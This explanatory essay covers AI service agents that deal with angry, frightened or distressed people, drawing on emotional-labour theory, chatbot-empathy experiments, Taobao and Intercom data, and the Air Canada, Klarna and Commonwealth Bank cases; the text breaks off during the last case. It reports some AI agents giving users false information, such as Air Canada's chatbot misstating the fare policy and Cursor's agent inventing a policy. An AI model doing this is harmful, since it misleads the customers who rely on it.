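# AI agents that deal with angry, frightened or suicidal people: customer service, benefits offices and crisis lines

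## What emotional labour is, and what changes when an AI does it

Emotional labour is the part of a job that consists of managing feelings, both those the worker shows and, often, those of the person they are dealing with. Complaints clerks do it, as do benefits officers who have to tell someone that a payment has stopped and volunteers on suicide lines. Organisations of all these kinds now give some of this work to AI service agents, systems that talk to the public and may also take actions such as issuing a refund. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces its replies word by word. When an agent reaches its limits, a human should take over, which the industry calls handover or escalation.

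The term "emotional labour" comes from *The Managed Heart* (1983), by the American sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild. She defined it as paid work that requires people to call up or suppress feeling so that their outward manner produces the right state of mind in someone else. Jobs of this kind involve face-to-face or voice-to-voice contact with the public, and employers use training and supervision to control how workers handle emotion. Hochschild sat in on classes at Delta Airlines' training centre, interviewed thirty flight attendants from several airlines, and talked to five bill collectors for contrast. She estimated that about a third of American workers, and about half of working women, held jobs that required substantial emotional labour.

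Feeling rules are the standards people use to work out what they should feel, such as sadness at a funeral. People settle these rules among themselves in private life, but at work the company writes them down. Delta's rules called for warmth even towards passengers who swore at the crew. The collection agency's rule called for anger, and one novice's boss would come in and ask if the novice couldn't get madder.

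A worker can obey a feeling rule by surface acting, which means displaying a feeling they don't have. A United Airlines veteran remembered being trained to respond to lost luggage, a late connection or a missing steak with "I know just how you feel." Deep acting means trying to have the feeling, so that the display follows naturally. A Delta instructor taught attendants to imagine that an abusive passenger had just been through something terrible. A man had once cursed at her and threatened to report her, and she later learned that his son had just died.

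Hochschild worried mostly about what emotional labour does to the worker. Someone who manufactures warmth all day may lose track of what she actually feels, and with it the information that feelings carry about how she stands towards what is happening. Hochschild calls this the signal function of feelings. The lasting use of her book is the vocabulary it provides for describing emotional labour. Her sample included only five bill collectors, and she presents the book more as a set of illustrated ideas than as an empirical report.

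### What the other person gets from it

The obvious benefit of emotional labour is calm, but Hochschild's material shows that calming people can mean withholding information from them. One flight attendant believed that if the plane had to ditch in the sea, she and her colleagues could keep the passengers from worrying too much, although she thought the chances of survival were slim. That might keep order in the cabin, but the passengers might feel entitled to know how much danger they were in.

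Upset people also want someone to believe them. One of the collectors phoned a family that owed $370 on a rented piano. The woman who answered said that the company had never delivered the stool, and that she was a schoolteacher and a principal. The collector kept insisting on the debt and slammed the phone down, and his boss laughed about her complaint the next day. In Hochschild's reading, the collector was lowering the woman's moral standing as well as demanding her money. She wanted somebody to treat her account of the stool as possibly true, so a calmer voice would not have helped her much.

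Someone who has been soothed and believed but still does not know what to do next is about where they started. Sympathy makes the next step easier to take but cannot replace it. When the anger drops, a good clerk offers a payment plan, a form, or a person to contact and a time to do it.

### What changes with software

An AI agent can apologise, express concern and stay patient throughout a conversation, and a synthetic voice can add a gentle tone. Whether it feels anything is disputed. *How Human is AI?* (2026), a paper on how the emotional tone of prompts affects ChatGPT and its users, argues that these models cannot experience feelings, though users can come away thinking the models care. Others leave the question open. If AI agents cannot feel, their sympathy is neither surface nor deep acting, because they have no feelings to hide and cannot work any up.

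*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) distinguishes the labour of feeling from the labour of putting feeling into words. People who ask an AI to help with romantic messages mostly still do the feeling themselves and hand over the wording. When an AI handles a customer-service chat, the organisation can supply the words without anyone on its side having the feeling. In writing, human staff differ from an AI less than this suggests. *Digital emotional labor* (2026), which draws on observation of service centres and interviews with staff and managers, found that human agents who work by text, with prewritten messages available, often come across as robotic and have to make an effort to show customers that they are real people.

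The organisation's control over the work changes more. The workers Hochschild studied always kept some discretion. After a passenger shouted a racist insult at her colleague, one flight attendant deliberately tripped and spilled a Bloody Mary on the passenger's white trouser suit. Some bill collectors departed from the official line and made private, good-faith deals with debtors. An AI agent gets its feeling rules as written instructions that apply to every contact, so the organisation loses this kind of revenge and probably the leniency too, unless it has given the agent the power to make exceptions.

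A clerk who grows uneasy about a caller has noticed something, perhaps before they can say what it is. Here the signal function of emotion benefits the caller. With an AI agent, the equivalent has to come from the model's processing of the caller's words or from a separate detector that somebody chose to build.

When an AI does emotional labour, some of the effort moves to the person using it. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) reports how young adults in the United States use chatbots to cope with emotions. One participant described a chatbot that matched her tone and pushed towards more extreme conclusions. While distressed, she had to argue with it and supply the context it had missed. Other participants told the chatbot beforehand what kind of answer they did not want. People in a crisis would find it hard to do either.

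### One contact, step by step

Suppose a woman phones her electricity company. Her supply goes off tomorrow, she has a small child, and she is frightened.

Speech-recognition software usually turns the caller's words into text, although some newer models take in the sound directly. A transcript leaves out her crying and long pauses, and if she types instead of phoning, the AI doesn't receive her voice at all. Speech recognition may also get her account number wrong, so that she has to say it again, louder. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which recognition failures increased the demand for human staff and worsened outcomes for customers.

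Next the system sorts the contact. Wang and colleagues describe this step on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, during a field experiment in August 2024 with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. The system sent standardised problems, less than a tenth of the total, to the AI and everything else to people. A rule like that sorts contacts by the type of problem, regardless of the state of the person who has it. Our frightened caller's problem would probably be labelled "question about a bill", which is a standard problem, and sent to the AI.

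The language model then receives her words along with the company's instructions and, typically, passages from its documents. If a passage is out of date, she gets a kindly worded wrong answer, which may be worse than a curt wrong answer because she is more likely to act on it. A stock phrase of sympathy can also start to sound like a refusal when it is repeated at every turn.

At each turn the model can either send a message or call a tool, such as a program that looks up her account or sets up a payment plan. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this stage with 580 tasks in ten fields, including banking, telecoms and telehealth. A second language model played the customer, who might be angry, frightened, sad, disgusted or, sometimes, pleased. The best agent completed an average of 78.6% of tasks over three runs, but only 66.5% were completed in all three. With a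 different model playing the customer, the best agent's figures were 55.9% and 32.2%. Because the results depend so much on which model plays the customer, they shouldn't be read as failure rates for real callers, and they don't show how much of the difficulty was caused by emotion. The gap between average and consistent success does mean that an agent that can set up the woman's payment plan may still fail to do so on the day she calls. The paper also describes agents that keep asking customers for facts the agents could have looked up, which makes the call harder for someone who is already frightened.

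Fin, a service agent from the software company Intercom, by default passes customers to a human if they ask for one or show frustration. On Taobao, a monitoring algorithm flagged chats that seemed likely to fail, and human supervisors could also step in on their own judgement. Frustration is a reasonable trigger for a shop, but it may well miss a caller who apologises for being a nuisance and says in a flat voice that she can't see a way through.

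The last step is a handover to a human. Often the caller waits alone in a queue and then has to explain everything again. In a warm handover, the human receives the context and someone or something stays with the caller during the wait. On Taobao, every AI chat had a named supervisor, but the handovers still went unevenly. Human intervention preserved the quality of service when the algorithm escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the AI, but it recovered much less when the escalation was due to the customer's frustration. In those frustrated chats, the supervisors also put in less effort, sending fewer messages and taking longer to seek information or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to timing, since the frustration had already built up by then, and supervisors who took over earlier on their own initiative kept up their effort better.

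That finding is uncertain because Alibaba randomised workers, not which customers became frustrated, and those customers may have had worse problems. Pay may also have affected effort. Workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, while their pay for AI-eligible chats depended on volume. That could explain low effort overall, but not why effort was lower for frustrated customers in particular. The AI dates from May 2024, so today's models may frustrate fewer people, but workers' lower effort with frustrated customers is less likely to improve on its own.

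### Answering, ranking and assisting

The electricity company's agent *answers* a distressed person. Two other uses of AI are often called by the same name. Software can *rank* the people who are waiting, so that a human reaches some of them sooner. It can also *assist* the human who answers, by drafting a reply or finding a document, while the human decides what to say.

Errors by these systems reach people in different ways. Staff can discard a bad draft if they have time to read it, but a service agent's bad answer goes straight to the customer. A bad ranking is the hardest error to notice, because the person it harms is still waiting while staff are busy with somebody else. So a good result for an assistant that works alongside counsellors is weak evidence that a chatbot replacing them would work, and a failure of such a chatbot is weak evidence against the assistant.

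Ranking by urgency is triage, which means deciding who gets help first and from whom. The researchers say Taobao's older rule-based chatbot also "triaged" customers, but it classified them by type of issue. A late parcel containing someone's medicine can therefore be classified the same way as any other late parcel.

Any system that looks for people at risk will sometimes miss someone who is at risk (a false negative) or flag someone who is not (a false positive, or false alarm). Making the system more sensitive generally means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, and how worthwhile that is depends heavily on how rare the danger is. A missed case mostly harms the person at risk, while a false alarm takes up staff time and can bring someone an intervention they never needed.

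### The containment rate

Service managers also track the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a human, whether or not the problem was solved. *1-800-ASK-USPS* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2021) defines it for the US Postal Service's automated phone line as the rate of calls not transferred to agents. That rate rose from 62% in fiscal year 2018 to 78% in the first eight months of fiscal 2021. Satisfaction also rose in surveys from 2019 and 2020, so high containment can go with decent service, although a survey at the end of a call is a poor way to reach people who hung up in anger.

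A company can raise its containment rate, the share of callers who never reach a person, without helping anyone new. Suppose that out of 100 callers, 60 get what they need from the machine, 25 give up and 15 reach a person. Containment is 85%. If the company then hides the option to speak to someone and ten of those 15 give up too, containment rises to 95%.

Intercom's pricing shows how this can affect what a vendor earns. Intercom charges the client company $0.99 for each resolution by Fin. A resolution counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped, leaves after an answer without asking for more, or stays silent for 24 hours. Intercom states on its help page that a customer who leaves because an answer frustrated them is an "assumed resolution", and the client pays. If Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a human by default, the client pays nothing. Intercom removes the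 charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, and on phone calls it charges nothing when the caller asks for a person or drops out during the transfer. It also advises clients to set rules that catch frustration early. Even so, Intercom earns more from an upset customer who leaves quietly than from one whom Fin passes to a human under the default rule.

Singh and colleagues, by contrast, count the task as failed when their simulated customer leaves dissatisfied, even if the agent would eventually have completed it. Commercial software can also separate abandoned calls from resolved ones. Google Cloud's *Voice virtual agent dashboard* separately counts calls the agent resolved, calls in which the customer demanded a human, and calls in which the customer left before either happened. Google Cloud's *Standard Reports* also count the people who came back within a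 set time. That number can be large even where humans answer most of the chats. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

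## Experiments on chatbots that show empathy to upset customers

A service agent that writes "I understand how upsetting this must be" follows much the same rule that airlines taught the flight attendants in Hochschild's book. Researchers in marketing and information systems have tested for several years whether the rule still works when customers know that a machine is writing. In a typical experiment, people imagine a problem with an order, chat with a bot, and then rate their satisfaction or the company. These ratings measure how people feel about the service a few minutes later, but they are little evidence of whether those people would have got any help. Most of the participants also had nothing at stake.

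### Cheerful bots

Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang started with cheerfulness, which is simpler to study than empathy because an agent can be cheerful without reading the customer's mood. Their *Bots with Feelings* (2022) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first, 155 Georgia Tech students sought help with an item missing from an order. The agent introduced itself as a person or as a bot, and was either neutral ("I am handling your request today") or delighted to help. Agents introduced as people averaged 5.86 on a seven-point satisfaction scale when neutral and 6.57 when cheerful, according to Mitchell's (2023) *Wall Street Journal* article on the study. Cheerfulness made no significant difference to the bots' scores.

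The second experiment suggests that two opposite reactions lay behind this flat result. In it, 88 people imagined returning a textbook to a cheerful or a neutral bot. Participants who wanted a friendly, social relationship with a service agent rated their satisfaction at 6.35 with the cheerful bot and 5.46 with the neutral one, while those who just wanted the transaction done gave the cheerful bot 6.28 and the neutral one 6.71. The groups were small, about 22 people each if they split evenly. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* also reports that it was after the chat that participants answered questions about what they wanted from a service agent, so the bot's manner may have influenced their answers.

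Han, Yin and Zhang explain the pattern by two opposing processes. An agent's good mood spreads to the customer, an effect psychologists call emotional contagion. But customers don't expect software to have moods, and a bot that says it is delighted violates that expectation. Their third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, supported the second process as the reason cheerfulness helps less when it comes from a bot than from a person.

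These findings are weak evidence about people in distress, because even the least satisfied group in the textbook experiment rated the service 5.22 out of 7. The chatbots are also old. According to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*, the sessions ran from 2019 to 2020, well before companies used large language models to serve customers.

### Empathy after a service failure

The same three researchers then studied customers with complaints. In *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) distinguished between a bot's sympathy for the customer's bad experience as a consumer and its sympathy over its own failure. The first made the bot seem warmer and improved ratings of the service, while the second made it seem less competent and lowered them. They call the evidence only "suggestive", but the second result is plausible, because an apology for misunderstanding reminds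 the customer of the mistake and they still have to type everything again.

Their later paper, "Bots with Empathy", appeared in the journal *MIS Quarterly* and is less favourable to empathetic bots. University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes three experiments, which included chats with a live language-model bot. The bots acknowledged and mirrored the customer's negative emotion. Customers often felt reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary. They found the bot less competent and gave lower ratings for service quality and satisfaction. University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) reports that the same tactic still worked for human agents. Both accounts give the direction of these effects but not their size, so a company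 can't use them to judge how much unwelcome sympathy matters compared with, for example, a faster refund.

The 2022 result, in which some sympathy helped, may be consistent with the 2026 one. "I'm sorry the camera arrived broken" is about an event. When a bot says "I can tell that you're frustrated, and I share that", it reveals that it has been assessing the customer's state of mind, and it also claims to have a feeling. Customers might accept the first sentence but resent the second. This is a guess about how the bots differed, and an experiment could test it by keeping the failure the same and changing only the sentence.

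### Humanlike bots and angry customers

A company can also make a bot seem more personal by giving it a name and a face. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) tested how this affects angry customers, using company records and four main experiments.

The records covered 461,689 chats with a mobile phone company's bot between September 2016 and August 2017. Every customer dealt with the same bot, a cartoon young woman whose profile page listed her likes and dislikes, so Crolic and colleagues counted how often customers addressed it by name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person. They measured anger by counting angry words. Angry customers who used the name more often were less satisfied, but using it made no difference among customers who used no angry words. The result was only just statistically significant, and customers had rated just 7.5% of the chats, although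 the analysis corrects for that. Angry people also use names sarcastically, which a word count can't detect.

The experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants to the bots. Online participants read about trouble with a camera they had bought or wanted to buy, then chatted, largely through drop-down menus, with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant". Jamie had a face and wrote in the first person. The researchers analysed data from between 171 and 365 people in each of the four experiments. A supplementary experiment used a sad story instead of the angry one.

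| Participants' situation | Measure | Plain bot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry story | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral story | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.16 | 3.44 (not significant) |
| Sad story | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry story, inconclusive answer | Rating of the company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry story, inconclusive answer | Intention to buy, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
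| Angry story, no warning | Rating of the company, out of 7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Angry story, warned not to hope for much | Rating of the company, out of 7 | 4.25 | 4.32 (not significant) |

Sad participants preferred Jamie. Crolic and colleagues had predicted that only anger would produce the penalty, because angry people look for someone to blame and punish, while sadness makes people less inclined to act. The phone company's records also showed the penalty for anger but not for sadness or anxiety. "Upset customers" is therefore too broad a category to design for, since a finding about angry customers is a poor guide to how a bot should talk to someone who is bereaved or frightened.

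The researchers attribute the anger result to disappointed expectations. Before the chat, people expected more of Jamie than of the plain bot (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7). Afterwards, they rated the two bots' efforts about the same. Jamie's penalty disappeared when the bot answered the question fully and confirmed that the camera would arrive in time. It also disappeared in the last experiment, when the bot warned people beforehand that it was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes up.

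Crolic and colleagues conclude that a company with a humanlike bot should play down what the bot can do. Their figures support dropping the humanlike persona at least as well. The company's rating was highest, at 4.63, when the bot was plain and customers got no warning about its limits. With the humanlike bot, Jamie, the warning raised the rating from 3.90 to 4.32. With the plain bot, the rating fell to 4.25 when the warning was added, though that drop may be due to chance.

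The explanation based on customers' anger is somewhat tentative. In a pretest for the first experiment, the "neutral" camera story scored 5.46 out of 7 for how angry it would make people, against 6.06 for the angry version. A different story, used as the angry version in the later experiments, also scored 5.46. Similar levels of expected anger therefore went with no penalty for Jamie in one experiment and a clear penalty in others. The samples and stories differed, but something besides the amount of anger seems to have affected the results. The researchers also found no significant difference between angry and neutral customers in how much inflated expectations mattered.

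The Jamie result is probably best read as a warning about bots that look capable but don't solve the problem. Current language models can solve more problems than drop-down menus can, which should shrink the penalty. But they also sound far more human, which may raise expectations again.

### Expectations, intrusion and scripts

Researchers have several explanations for why a machine's warmth can backfire. Customers may expect too much of the machine and feel let down, they may dislike having it read their emotions, or they may find its sympathy scripted.

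Disappointed expectations are the best-supported explanation, because Crolic and colleagues manipulated expectations directly and the penalty disappeared. But their experiments were about competence. They gave the bot a face and a name and didn't vary how much sympathy it expressed, so they can't show whether people mind a machine commenting on their feelings.

In "Bots with Empathy," human agents could express empathy without provoking the reaction that chatbots did, so the tactic can't be the whole cause. Yin says that empathy from a chatbot "can feel intrusive and undermine trust." This comparison doesn't show whether customers object to a machine detecting their anger or to it claiming to care about it. An experiment could separate the two by having one bot tell customers that it has detected frustration, without offering sympathy, and another give every customer the same sympathetic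 sentence before they write anything. If people mainly dislike a machine detecting their anger, the first bot should annoy them more.

The evidence for the script explanation comes mostly from voice agents. *The Feeling Skills Gap* reports three experiments comparing how customers responded when a person or a voice-driven AI put things right after a service failure. Customers thought the company cared less about their needs when the AI did it. They also saw less empathy in the AI, which statistically accounted for lower satisfaction and loyalty. The paper attributes this to "parametric reductionism", meaning that AI reduces a person's experience to a few measurable quantities and produces an answer that customers recognise as formulaic. But somebody who felt spied on would presumably also rate the AI low on empathy, so the ratings don't show which process was responsible.

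In the same experiments, the gap appeared only when the task called for emotional skill. When fixing the service failure was an analytical problem, the AI did not harm customers' opinion of the company. A double charge on a bill is mostly an analytical problem, even if the customer is furious about it. The kind of help a customer needs may matter more here than the strength of the emotion.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person operates what participants believe is an autonomous machine. Apologies and expressions of empathy had little impact, and a highly engaged approach that tried to lift the customer's mood did barely better than a less engaged one. Inappropriate responses had a clearer effect, with anger following 24.2% of them. The researchers suspect that sympathy had little effect because people believed they were talking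 to a machine. This is plausible, but showing it would require a comparison group who knew about the hidden person.

### One bot under two labels

*Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) describes the support for artificial empathy in recent studies as mixed, so it is too early to conclude from the evidence so far that empathetic bots are a bad idea. One of the more informative favourable experiments is about anger at work.

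UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes an experiment in which Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih asked more than 1,200 people to write at least 80 words about something at work that had made them angry. Each person then chatted with an AI bot that had the details of their incident. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to Emily Carter, a human expert in emotional regulation with a profile photo. In both groups, the bot began some conversations with emotional validation, saying that it was starting to see why the event was so troubling and that it felt concerned too. In the other conversations, it stuck to the facts.

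Anger fell in all four groups. The table gives the average fall in points on a seven-point scale.

| | No validation | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Labelled as a human | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Validation raised scores by about a quarter of a point, whether the chat partner was labelled human or AI. The AI label lowered them by about three tenths of a point, with or without validation. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people generally resent empathy from a machine, because validation should then have scored lower than plain facts under the AI label. Participants' ratings of how well the chat had helped followed the same order, from 3.45 for the factual AI to 4.3 for the validating "human".

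Every group in the experiment had a conversation. Writing about an annoying colleague and then waiting a few minutes might lower anger by itself, so the differences between groups are more informative than the drops in anger within them.

The same tactic probably helps here and backfires in customer service because a service agent speaks for the company that caused the problem. When it says that it shares the customer's frustration, the customer may wonder why it doesn't fix the problem. Li and Shih's participants were angry with somebody else, and the bot was not withholding a refund. If so, a benefits agency's bot would have the same difficulty as a customer service bot, because the agency stopped the payment. A bot on a support line is closer to the one in the workplace experiment, although nobody in that experiment was in a crisis.

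### Telling customers that a human is available

Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson studied a different sentence in the script, the one that tells customers they can talk to a person. *Chatbots are cost-effective but can create customer fury* (2022) reports that customers were more likely to become aggressive when the bot mentioned this late, after it had failed them. The late offer made them more likely to cope by dealing with their feelings instead of the problem, for example by taking them out on the company. Huang and Dootson advise companies to mention the human option before anything goes wrong.

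The result reversed for customers who felt that they were participating heavily in the service, and they reacted more aggressively if the offer came early. Dootson suggests that such customers value a relationship with the company and take an early offer as a sign that it has staff to spare but didn't think them worth a person from the start. The researchers hadn't expected this result, so the explanation is a guess made after the fact. If it is right, these customers want a person from the start, and changing when the offer comes won't satisfy them. The main finding agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw on Taobao, where supervisors who stepped in before the frustration had built up kept working harder on the chat.

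### Soothing debtors

Nearly all the experiments above used invented grievances, but Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Does Bot Gender Matter?*, analysed real calls in which AI voicebots in China contacted customers about overdue loans. The bot checked the customer's identity, stated the debt, explained the consequences of not paying, and asked whether the customer intended to pay. Each customer got one call, a day or two after the payment fell due. The odds that the customer promised to pay were 28.3% higher with a female voice than with a male voice. If half of customers promised a male-voiced bot that they would pay, about 56% would promise a female-voiced one.

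The difference was larger on weekdays and among customers who started out uncooperative. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to stereotypes that lead people to hear a woman's voice as warmer, become less defensive and stay in the conversation. However, the voices were not assigned at random. The client company and a designer chose one voice for a whole line of business, sometimes according to the designer's taste, so the female-voiced bots may have had better scripts or debts that were easier to collect.

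The bill collectors Hochschild studied worked under a rule that called for anger, but these calls suggest that a gentler manner may collect more money. It may not help the debtor, though. A frightened person who has calmed down may promise money they need for rent, and that call would count as a success under the study's measure.

### When anger pays

Companies can also use software to detect angry customers and offer them something, such as a refund or a faster route to a person. Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?* reports that some customers have already learned that they can get bigger discounts by exaggerating their complaints to a chatbot. In *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used game theory to model mathematically how companies and customers act when each anticipates the other.

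An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose 100 customers write to a shop. Twenty are furious because the shop treated them badly, and the other 80 have minor complaints. Software gives a $10 credit to anyone whose message it classes as furious. It correctly flags 95% of furious messages and wrongly flags 5% of mild ones. If everyone writes honestly, 19 of the 20 badly treated customers and 4 of the other 80 get the credit.

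But a customer with a minor complaint can also write a furious message. That raises the chance of a credit from 5% to 95%, which is worth $9 on average. Suppose the time and embarrassment of faking rage amount to a loss of about $6. Then all 80 come out ahead by faking it, so they do. The shop now gives out 95 credits, of which 76 go to people with minor complaints and only 19 (20%) go to the badly treated customers.

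If the shop switches to worse software that flags 70% of furious messages and 20% of mild ones, faking anger raises the chance of a credit by 50 percentage points, which is worth $5. Faking costs $6, so nobody does it. The shop gives out 30 credits, 14 to badly treated customers and 16 to others, and the badly treated customers' share rises to 47%. A weaker signal can therefore produce a better allocation. The Daily Upside's *Why Customer Service Needs Less Emotionally Savvy AI* quotes Yu as saying that "a moderate level of algorithmic noise" can reduce the incentive to misrepresent emotions.

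But 6 of the 20 badly treated customers now get nothing, compared with 1 before. That may be tolerable for a $10 credit, but it would be much harder to defend if the reward were a place near the front of the queue for a counsellor. A better option for the shop is to keep the good software and lower the reward to $6. Faking then gains $5.40, which still isn't worth the trouble, so 19 of the 20 get their credit and only 4 of the other 80 do. The shop can add further compensation based on its records of what went wrong.

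The full model includes factors that this example leaves out, such as the harm to a company's reputation when customers vent in public. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* concludes that emotion-sensing AI is worth adopting if that harm is negligible next to the loss from giving help to the wrong people. It also concludes that a stronger AI isn't always better for society and that emotion-driven allocation needs regulation. These results come from a model and don't show how many real customers exaggerate.

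Anger is an unreliable measure of need because customers can exaggerate it, and also because people in urgent need may not be angry. Software that detects anger, however accurate, will usually miss a frightened woman whose electricity will be cut off tomorrow. The disconnection date in her account is a better reason to transfer her to a person, and she can't fake it. Yu recommends using AI as a first layer and having people judge the cases that depend on tone, irony or mixed feelings. That would help her only if something other than anger gets her case to a person.

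## Companies that put AI in front of upset customers: Air Canada, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Unlike nearly everyone in those experiments, Jake Moffatt had something at stake. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes what happened next.

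Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares. It replied that someone who had to leave immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate with a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after the trip.

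Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day for $794.98 (Canadian), and a few days later bought a return ticket for $845.38. They applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February they sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

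Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the death. The human agent said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but the tribunal saw no evidence that the agent said whether Moffatt could claim it afterwards. Moffatt therefore reached a person within hours, but the error went uncorrected. A handover does little to correct a bot's mistake if the human can't see what the bot wrote and the customer has no reason to bring it up.

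### The airline's defence and the ruling

The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The famous claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions is therefore Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument. Rivers himself considered the chatbot part of the website and held Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

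Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim, but Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What the customer must prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's actual policy |
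| It made the statement negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Rivers found that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost $979.48, and awarded the difference, $650.88, as damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total Air Canada had to pay to $812.02.

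The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether suitable terms could have protected it. The fourth finding is the most useful for distressed customers. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to compare two pages of a website, and someone who has just lost a relative and has to fly tomorrow is unlikely to do so.

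The chatbot was polite throughout, but Moffatt needed an accurate answer, or else an employee with the authority to honour the inaccurate one. Honouring it would have cost Air Canada less than losing the case did.

The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a person had probably written the reply in advance. Language models can also invent a policy. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor complained that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. An AI support agent called Sam told them this was expected under a new policy, which didn't exist. Some users said they were cancelling before a co-founder, Michael Truell, publicly corrected the reply. Air Canada's customers could at least have found the true rule by clicking the link. The Cursor incident didn't lead to a ruling, but the third element would be harder to apply there, because nobody at the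 company could have proofread a reply that the model composed on the spot. Reasonable care would then have to mean something like testing the agent, restricting what it may state about policy, and correcting errors quickly.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made one of the best-known attempts to replace human agents. Its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to company figures in *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024).

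If the 700 figure describes that first month, each of those hypothetical agents would have handled nearly 3,300 chats, or about 20 an hour in a 160-hour month. Human agents can run several chats at once, but that pace still implies most of the chats were short and simple. Human agents also still had more than a million chats a month to handle.

Finextra reported that Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as it stopped replacing people who left, and that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted to reduce it to 2,000. The drop is a poor measure of how many service agents the AI replaced, because Klarna also used a few thousand agents employed by outside contractors.

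In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring so that customers could always reach a human. The new human agents would log in remotely "in an Uber-type of setup", and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the outsourced agents. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that California will require companies by law to give customers access to a human from January 2027.

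Klarna's AI was still handling about two-thirds of enquiries, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*. That was about the same share as in its first month, so the service had never been AI-only. The changes were that Klarna now promised customers access to a human and planned to employ those agents on a different kind of contract. Many outlets, including Outsource Accelerator, reported this as the company abandoning AI.

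It is hard to tell how much quality fell. Klarna's spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, said that since the launch, response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had dropped by 25%. Both figures are compatible with Siemiatkowski's complaint, because neither separates upset customers from everybody else. If most contacts are simple, faster answers to them will improve the average even while service gets worse for customers who dispute a debt or have fallen behind on payments.

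By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). The number of agents had risen by more than a fifth in the year of the supposed retreat. On 17 November 2026 the company announced another assistant, which works through WhatsApp and iMessage. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that it is meant to help with shopping, bookings and returns, and that Klarna envisages it handling other everyday service requests. Only a small group of early users has access so far.

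Klarna's experience suggests that a company can automate most of its chats and still decide it needs people for the rest. I would be wary of using it as proof that AI can or can't replace service staff.

### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of these were customer service jobs that the bank planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its line for incoming enquiries. The bank said the bot answered simple queries and had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Its staff were in a position to check that claim.

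But staff said calls were going up, managers were scrambling to offer overtime, and team leaders were answering phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

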